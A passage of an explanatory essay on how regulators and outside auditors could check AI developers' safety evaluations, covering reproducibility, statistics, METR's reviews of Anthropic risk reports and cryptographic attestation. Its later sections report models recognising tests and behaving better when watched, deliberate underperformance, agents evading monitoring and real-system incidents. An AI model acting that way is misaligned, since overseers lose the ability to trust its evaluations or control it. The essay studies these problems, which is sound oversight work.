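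Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though lawyers could argue about whether "new" includes duties that already exist. The bill would preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally, which should include the consumer law behind Alabama's subpoena. A state could therefore lose the power to require a risk summary but still subpoena the files behind a misleading summary that a company published voluntarily. The state would have fewer published claims to compare against the files, however, and so less reason to suspect a problem.

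The bill may change again, because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Illinois could then probably keep its yearly audit if the federal law had no equivalent. It would be harder to decide whether a state law protects people more if it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal law but lower fines. Broadband Breakfast lists who would make such decisions as an open question.

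## Reproducing a developer's evaluation from its documentation alone

A state that lost the power to demand files would have to work from what developers publish, as outside researchers already do. A demanding standard for a published account is that an outsider could use it to rebuild the evaluation, run it and get a similar score. New York wrote a version of that standard into law in December 2025 and repealed it three months later. Developers' public reports seldom meet the standard. Developers omit some details for good reasons, such as keeping weapons questions secret, but they also omit settings that would take only one line to report.

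### What a stranger needs to know

Suppose a university laboratory wants to repeat Merrow's virology test. It needs to know:

- the exact version of Merrow-3, because a developer produces several during training;
- which safeguards were on during the test, including filters and training to refuse;
- the 200 questions, with any images;
- any questions or runs that Merrow left out of the score;
- the scaffold, down to the wording of the instructions;
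- the sampling settings, such as "temperature" (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token) and how long the model may reason before it answers;
- the limits on tokens and time;
- the number of attempts per question, and whether the score is their average or the best of them;
- how Merrow marked the answers, including the marking model and its instructions;
- who the human virologists were, how they scored and what help they had;
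- the rule that turns a score into a judgement about risk.

Without the human scores and the rule, the laboratory could match Merrow's 48% exactly and still not know whether it mattered.

A missing detail can change a score by several points. Suppose a later model, Merrow-6, refuses 23 of the 200 questions and answers 110 of the others correctly. If Merrow leaves refusals out, the score is 110 out of 177, or 62%. If the laboratory counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 110 out of 200, or 55%. Both methods are reasonable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside biosecurity assessment of an OpenAI model, leaves refusals out of its knowledge scores. SecureBio warns that these scores cover only the questions the model answered and don't measure the help available to users when the safeguards are on.

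STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers most of the list above. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, from the threat a test relates to through to how the results are interpreted. But it asks for only the number of questions and one example, so a developer could meet every criterion without enabling anyone to repeat a private test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication if the model version, scaffold or test is private. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a clear account of a bad test would score well.

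*EvalCards* adds two details that a list for biology tests can miss. Readers need to know which languages the developer tested and, if a model accepts both images and text, whether a score involved both.

### A biology test in a September 2026 system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model can analyse and design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. This skill has many peaceful uses, but it could also help someone enhance a pathogen or design a toxin. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It must predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences that score as high as possible. Anthropic ran the test with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, which graded the results.

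| Item | What Anthropic's account of the test contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5.1 | Given |
| Safeguards | Final version, so not the helpful-only one; nothing on filters | Partial |
| Test items | A description of the task; the sequences are unpublished | Missing |
| Exclusions | Nothing on failed or discarded runs | Missing |
| Scaffold | A container with a GPU and standard Python libraries; no prompt | Partial |
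| Sampling settings | No temperature or reasoning setting | Missing |
| Token and time limits | One million tokens and two hours of tool use | Given |
| Attempts | Eight per model, with benchmarks that use the mean | Given |
| Grading | Two measures; not how Dyno scores a newly invented sequence | Partial |
| Human baseline | 57 participants and their time limit; not their tools | Partial |
| Rule for judging risk | Two benchmarks for "notable capability"; no rule linking them to the risk threshold | Partial |

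An outsider could use this description to build a similar test but could not run the same one. Withholding the sequences lets Anthropic be confident that the model did not see them in training. The other gaps are harder to justify. For example, Anthropic mentions only "a GPU" here, although it specifies a single H100 for a different biology test on the following pages. A faster GPU would let the model try more ideas in two hours.

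The grading gap is more serious for design than for prediction. Anyone with the data could check the predictions by calculating a Spearman correlation, which measures how well the model's ranking of the sequences matches the true ranking. But the design score depends on how well a new sequence would work, so an outside evaluator would have to make the sequence and measure it in a laboratory, or use whatever method Dyno uses.

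Anthropic's chart of individual runs also leaves out those that scored below the median human. The chart still gives the mean for each group, and a reader could count the omitted runs by subtracting the number of visible points from eight, but could not see their individual scores.

Reproducing the scores exactly would not show whether Anthropic judged the risk correctly. Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability are a mean score above the 75th percentile of the human participants and a mean score above the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on design and prediction, and one of its eight runs beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons. It treats the RNA test as "necessary but insufficient" and relied heavily on experts, who found that the model had few new ideas and was poor at strategy. That judgement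 may well be right, but an outsider could not derive it from the RNA scores alone.

Anthropic clearly identifies the model version used for this test, but the card is inconsistent about other tests. In the summary, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot, but it later attributes several scores on known biological weapons to an earlier helpful-only snapshot, without saying which ones. A laboratory that wanted to reproduce the card's virology score of 58% would have to work out which snapshot to request.

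OpenAI also uses tests that outsiders cannot rebuild. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Once the academics publish, outsiders could reconstruct some of the test, but by then new models may have been trained on the answers.

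### What reviews of model reports have found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers separately graded the report's account, then all three discussed the grades and settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the results.

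They compared the reports on 23 criteria. Eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were only ever partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any report. No report gave an example question, full details of how the company had drawn out the model's ability, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

The quality of the documentation also varied between tests. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, but its account of a set of long-form questions met only 8 of 22. The best account in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

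Google DeepMind's report gave no human baseline. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the comparison on one test was rough because the humans had taken a harder version. Readers of the original chart could see that the model was improving but not that it had reached expert level.

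The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report for their best model, or too little about biology to grade, so the sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was. But the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and their reporting may have improved since. Anthropic's RNA test suggests uneven progress, since Anthropic clearly stated the limits on tokens and attempts but still did not fully describe the settings.

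Reports on open-weight models should be easier to check, because outsiders can run the models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 of them. In eight, the developers had rerun the models they compared theirs with under one set of conditions, as Mistral did for its 7B model. In 22, they copied at least some of the comparison scores from other reports. Copying can be unavoidable if a rival's model is closed, but readers who don't know which scores were copied can't tell whether a gap comes from the models or from how each company ran the test. Only eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation.

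*Evaluation Cards* gathers reported results from 35 developers into a common format, which makes gaps easier to find but cannot fill in settings that nobody reported.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which compares the scores of 34 models, found that developers reported most scores for frontier models and that independent verification came weeks to months after release.

### When outsiders got a different score

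FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of them, when the next-best model solved 2%, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result of about 10% (date from Crouse (2025), *OpenAI's o3*).

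Epoch had created the test and so had much more information than an outsider would, but it still could not say exactly why the scores differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power while the model worked on each problem, or a different set of problems, since an earlier edition had 180 and a later one 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, added another explanation. According to Business Ghana, the foundation said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested.

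These explanations are plausible, but they do not show how much each cause contributed to the 15-point gap. They also do not suggest that OpenAI lied. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the results it published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. But anyone who remembered only the headline score would have overestimated the model that customers could buy. Conversely, if a developer ran a safety test on a weaker version than the one it sold, the public would underestimate the danger.

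Reproducing the score would not have shown that the test was sound. Epoch AI now adjusts results on the original FrontierMath for an error rate of 43% in tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in tier 4.

Large mismatches may be uncommon. Epoch AI also compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with its own results for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most developers' scores were close to Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. GPQA is public and only requires a model to pick an answer, so it is easier to run correctly than a private test where the model works for hours with tools. The comparison is good evidence that developers do not routinely inflate scores that others can easily check, but weaker evidence about scores that others cannot check.

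Two testers sometimes use the same name for different tests. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio later obtained 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, while SecureBio required them to identify every correct answer. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so neither made a mistake.

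In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had updated its software for running the VCT to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% with the old software and 55% with the new, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% and then 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter for its risk assessment, which is reasonable because both models scored far above the human experts' 22%. But an outsider who used the old software to check the new scores would have found a mismatch for both models.

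Scores can also change because the developer changes the product. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of which prompts, from a set of 542 on biology, models from ten developers refuse to answer. Most results were stable between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. An adjustment to the model's filters could produce such a jump. Two laboratories that tested the model a month apart could therefore get different results and both be right, so a report on safeguards needs to give the date of the test.

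The documentation also has to identify the exact variant tested, because several variants can share a model's name on the same day. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, SecureBio tested several variants that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. An early variant with its biological filters off refused only 2.1% of requests in a test on evading DNA screening, the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. If OpenAI had published only "GPT-6.2 Astra, filters off", someone rerunning the test could have obtained either 2.1% or 100%.

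### How much the scaffold and the computer matter

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the causes of mismatched results into how testers run a benchmark, such as the prompt and the scoring, and how they access the model, such as which company hosts it. The Decoder reports that Epoch considers the scaffold and the hosting company especially influential. Epoch also compared four popular testing libraries and found that they used different prompts and temperatures for the same GPQA questions. A report that names the benchmark but not the library therefore leaves several settings unspecified.

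The scaffold affects scores on Terminal-Bench, a test in which an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 80.5% with Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers. Each score has a margin of 2.3 points, so some of that gap may be chance. Still, if a developer published the first score and an outsider published the second, they would appear to disagree about the same model.

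The computer running the evaluation can matter more than that. Anthropic ran the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allocations of computing resources. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own memory limit. If that limit is exactly the memory in the task's specification, a brief spike in memory use can shut the container down, and an agent that was about to succeed fails. The official leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

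ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations. This is more than the usual gap between the top models on a leaderboard. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented accidental failures. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks they could not solve before. There is therefore no single correct amount of memory that an outsider could assume if the developer didn't report one. An allocation that is too small makes the model look weaker than it is, while a very large one may exceed what most users have, though perhaps not what a well-funded attacker has.

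Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's approach to setting time, processor and memory limits. Its makers first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. As a result, fewer runs failed because the agent ran out of time, but scores from version 4.0 cannot be compared with those from earlier versions.

Even complete documentation can go out of date. Snorkel AI reports that version 2.1 of the benchmark fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Others had resource limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, or instructions that did not match how the test marked the result. Someone who followed the original instructions perfectly a year later might have failed to reproduce a score that was accurate when the developer published it.

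### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose Merrow reports 62% for Merrow-6, and the laboratory, with its own set of 200 questions of the same kind, gets 55%. Before looking for an explanation, it should check whether there is anything to explain. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is for the difference between these two scores:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

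The gap of 7 points is only 1.4 times the standard error. If the model's true score were the same on both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The laboratory has no good grounds either to accuse Merrow or to clear it, because the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 17 points.

To detect a true gap of 7 points reliably, both sides would need more questions. Statisticians often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions per run is then:

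(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.07² ≈ 770

The laboratory cannot reach 80% power by writing more questions, because Merrow's score is based on only 200 questions. Even with unlimited questions of its own, the laboratory would detect a real 7-point gap only about half the time.

Using the same questions helps much more. The laboratory can then compare the two runs question by question, so question difficulty no longer adds noise. The remaining noise depends on how often the runs disagree. If *b* is the share of questions that only Merrow's run got right, and *c* is the share that only the laboratory's run got right, the standard error of the difference between the two scores for *n* questions is √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*).

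| Comparison of 62% with 55% | Standard error on 200 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions in each run | 4.9 points | About 770 per run |
| Same questions; runs disagree on 54 of 200 | 3.6 points | About 425 |
| Same questions; runs disagree on 26 of 200 | 2.5 points | About 200 |

If the runs disagreed on only 26 questions, Merrow's existing test would be large enough. But the laboratory would need both the questions and Merrow's mark for each one, and developers' public reports usually give only total scores. A regulator that can demand documents should ask for the individual marks.

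A statistically convincing gap would still not show that Merrow had misreported its score. The 23 refusals could explain it completely.

Real agents' scores vary considerably between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at tasks from the software benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same setup would differ by more than about 4 points one time in twenty.

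Developers can reduce this kind of noise by repeating the test and averaging the results. SecureBio averages at least ten runs for its VCT scores, which makes the standard deviation of the averaged score about two-thirds lower than that of a single run. Averaging does not help with a badly chosen set of questions, or with a model that behaves differently because it has recognized a test.

Chance cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath and Epoch's score of 10%. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the earlier edition and Epoch used the 290 in the later one, the standard error of the difference was about 3.7 points, roughly a quarter of the 15-point gap.

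### What developers withhold, and who could see it

If test questions appear online, later models may learn the answers in training and score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. This is the best reason for keeping Dyno's sequences private. The Mythos 5.1 card also includes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening, and publishing a full record of the model's successes would be dangerous. A scaffold may also be a trade secret.

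None of these reasons applies to most of the smaller gaps in the RNA test's documentation. Anthropic could state the temperature, the type of GPU, whether its filters were on and whether it had discarded any runs, without helping a terrorist or revealing much to a rival. Reed and colleagues argue that developers can usually publish an example question too, with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. A single example would do little harm even if it ended up in training data.

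Keeping the questions secret also doesn't help if the developer already has them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch holds back. Epoch can compare a model's score on those 50 with its score on the other 250, and a much lower score on the 50 would suggest that the model had learned from the others. But for a model that scores around 25%, the standard error of that comparison is nearly 7 points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. Holding back more problems would be a better safeguard.

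For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues propose a public statement by a third party who has seen them. The value of that statement depends on its wording. If a government AI institute wrote that it had "reviewed the methodology", readers would not know whether it had seen the discarded runs or only a longer description of the test. It would be more useful for the institute to list the checklist items it had received, and to state whether it had tried to run the test and what score it got.

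The European Commission is in a better position than the public, because it receives Model Reports and can request more information. But it might not get everything it needs to repeat the RNA test. Anthropic sent the model's outputs to Dyno for grading, so Anthropic may not have the answers, and the Commission cannot use Article 91 to demand them from Dyno.

Dyno might be able to help without giving away the answers. Another of its tests for Anthropic asks models to predict whether modified virus shells will assemble correctly. The models submit their predictions once to an interface that Dyno runs. A regulator with access to the right version of the model could submit its own run the same way and get a score back, and Dyno's test would stay private. The regulator would still have to ask Anthropic for the prompt, the reasoning settings and the details of any discarded runs.

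## Auditing an evaluation compared with rerunning it

A regulator that matched Anthropic's score on Dyno's test would still not know whether Anthropic had judged the risk correctly. To find out, it would have to examine Anthropic's argument from the scores to the judgement. METR did this in October 2026 for Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the evidence fell far short of supporting a confident claim. A rerun could not have produced that finding, because the dispute was not about any one score.

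### METR's audit of a risk argument

Anthropic's August risk report rests its case on misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

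Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". They could compare parts of the argument with each other, but could not check them against the underlying logs.

Even so, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an account of how a model got past a monitor could help another model do the same. But anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

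METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Good alignment training might also work on a more capable model, but the argument from limited abilities would no longer apply. The review covered models as they stood in July, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 by the time METR published it.

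Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four weaker claims, which concern its earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models actually received, and tests of their behaviour. Such an argument can look stronger than it is if the evidence for its claims overlaps. Suppose a sceptic initially puts the probability of misalignment at 50% and thinks each of the four claims cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 1%. If all four rely on tests that the models can recognise, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the probability falls only to around 25%. These numbers are invented, but an auditor has to ask how much the pieces of evidence overlap, a question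 that rerunning the evaluations would not raise.

METR could not tell from the report alone whether the examples were typical or how often the monitoring missed something. It was also not confident that such methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that after Anthropic's comments they changed some wording and a point of method, but no conclusions. The veto still matters to anyone who relies on such reviews, because the public might never learn about a review that a developer blocked.

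### What other reviews found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has agreed each time that the risk was low. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. The table compares the four reviews from 2026.

| Subject and month of review | What METR received | Was the risk low? | Main criticism |
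|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March | Unredacted report and other non-public material | Yes, very low but not negligible | The model may have recognised the alignment tests |
| Automated research, May | Report and other non-public material | Yes, but the report did not show it | A staff survey proved little |
| Misalignment, October | Internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | Evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
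| Automated research, November | Private report and extensive internal data | Yes | Models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

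The miscount alone would matter little. If Merrow asked 16 engineers whether its model could replace a researcher and none said yes, the true share who thought so could still be as high as 17%, or 18% with 15 answers. The small sample is the larger problem, and an auditor can see it without questioning anyone again. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before then. Repeating the survey would not have revealed this omission.

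METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion had it relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, but METR still found, in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

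The March review also relied on hindsight. METR (2026) would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The full review (METR, 2026) also cites METR's own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, which METR had not collected for the review, and preliminary results from its unreleased tests. A regulator judging a model before release has no record of public use to draw on, so it should expect to be less sure than METR was, or to need more tests.

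### More access and more redactions

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's risk analyses.

METR used much deeper access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. With the extra data, METR again found the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is serious, so a developer can correctly judge its models safe and still be late to notice that it should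 prepare.

Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what the important ones covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one, but the public has only METR's.

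A regulator could do better here, because it can demand the same evidence and keep it confidential. It could also ask METR and Anthropic separately how they interpreted that evidence.

METR has also compared companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several ways an agent could avoid that monitoring.

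### When the records are wrong

An auditor depends on records that the developer made, and the developer can misread them by honest mistake. Before Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, it used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

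Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, although a scan that looks for web addresses and similar signs can miss a case that left none.

The logs of the fourth incident existed all along, but an auditor who checked Anthropic's July account against the files Anthropic had searched would have found no discrepancies. It would have been better to ask how Anthropic chose those files and to check a sample of the ones it left out. The prospect of an outside reader also helped, since preparing to share the set of logs led Anthropic to find it.

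Sometimes only a test will expose a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. An auditor of the February verdict might have read a correct description of how the filters worked without learning where they were switched off. Sending a few forbidden requests through the system the contractors used would have revealed the gap in minutes.

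Rerunning a test has the same advantage, because it produces new evidence. If Merrow doctored its logs so that 134 correct answers became 96, an auditor could count 96 in the logs and accept the result. A rerun with a result near 134 would force Merrow to explain the difference, but it would still repeat any flaw in the test's design.

### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test is least informative when the model detects the test and changes its behaviour in response. Volkswagen designed its cars' software to detect laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution while they lasted, so repeating a test gave the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. In an interview about AI audits, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the difficulty of making safety evaluations deception-proof as the "Volkswagen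 problem".

An AI model could behave this way without anyone having programmed it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models have probably improved.

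A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result, but researchers can check whether it does. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing the internal states associated with being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so at least part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on noticing the test.

METR raised the same worry about Opus 4.6 in its March review. It had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested that similar behaviour might remain undetected. An auditor can search transcripts for remarks by the model that it is probably being tested. The regulator should not spend time repeating a test that drew many such remarks, though a model that made none may still have recognised the test.

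Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that is careful whenever it believes the stakes are real can still do harm if it wrongly believes it is in a test.

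A rerun is more useful for checking Merrow's virology score than for checking a claim that the model is honest. A model that recognises the virology test can hide its ability only by giving worse answers on purpose, whereas a model that recognises a test of whether it would deceive its users can spoil the result just by behaving well.

### Is it the right model?

A regulator that tests Merrow-3 over the internet sees only the answers. Merrow could send it answers from a weaker model, either on purpose or by mistake, perhaps because an engineer updated the server.

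*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) studied this problem among companies that host open-weight models. It compared the distribution of answers from commercial services with that of answers from the weights Meta had published, and found a detectable difference in 11 of 31 cases. The method needed an average of only about ten answers per prompt. A host may cause such a difference without cheating, for example by compressing a model to save money or by using faulty software.

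The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the model. Anyone can download a copy of Llama, but only Merrow has a copy of Merrow-3, so the regulator's best substitute may be the version on sale, which it can use through a customer account.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests that use only a model's text output struggle to detect a substitution that is subtle or happens only some of the time. Merrow would not need to replace many answers. Suppose Merrow-3 would get 134 of the 200 virology questions right, or 67%, while an older model would get 30%. If Merrow secretly sent 16 of the questions to the older model, it would lose about six correct answers and score 128, or 64%, just below the 65% threshold. A regulator could not tell from a three-point change that another model had answered some of the questions.

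Cai and colleagues got stronger results when they could see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Developers often hide these probabilities, so a regulator with the power to demand access should ask for them.

### Proving that a stated model took a stated test

A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of a model's weights when it releases the model. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the string. A regulator that later receives the weights can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one. But the hash does not show which weights a server used to answer a question.

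Secure hardware can help with that. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, record exactly what they loaded and sign that record with a secret key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used this technique in *Attestable Audits* (2025) to run safety benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. The auditor does not see the weights, the developer does not see the questions, and both get a signed result. This would suit Merrow's virology test well, since each side has a secret to protect.

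The weak point is that the machine's owner could forge the signed statements. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could do this by extracting secret keys from recent Intel and AMD chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer that tests its model in its own data centre has that access. The regulator could have the model tested on someone else's computer, but the developer would then have to trust that computer's owner with its weights.

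Cryptographic proofs let a developer run the model and show mathematically that the published answer came from weights with a particular hash, without requiring trust in a machine. A "zero-knowledge" proof does this without revealing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs for benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

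The main obstacle is the time a proof takes. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM system could prove a computation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If one such proof covered each answer, proving Merrow's 200 answers would take about 50 hours. That would be bearable, but frontier models are much larger, and an agent that works for hours on a test produces far more text than a virology answer contains.

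Neither method protects against selective reporting, since Merrow could obtain a valid proof for every run and still hide some of the runs. A regulator could prevent this by making developers register each test before running it and account for every registered run. A proof also cannot show that the questions were good. These methods would replace the part of a rerun that confirms the score, but the auditor would still have to do the same work.

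### How much access is enough?

Black-box access is a defensible minimum for checking claims about what a model can do. If Merrow advertises that Merrow-3 solves 80% of a set of coding tasks, a tester with an ordinary account can run the tasks and check the score. But safety claims usually say that a model cannot do something dangerous, and a tester who fails to make the model do it may have failed for reasons other than the model's inability.

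Taylor, Black and colleagues staged a contest on this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and the other team tried to identify which ones did. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internal states seemed more promising but produced false alarms. Training a model on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so improvement did not prove that a model had underperformed deliberately.

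This last problem would matter less for Merrow's claim. The regulator wants to know whether anyone could get Merrow-3 to 65%, so it is relevant if a little training gets it there, whether or not the model had been underperforming on purpose. White-box access is therefore better for finding out how dangerous a model could be than for proving that it misled its testers.

METR's own tests also show how hard it is for an outside evaluator to put an upper limit on a model's ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It concluded that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

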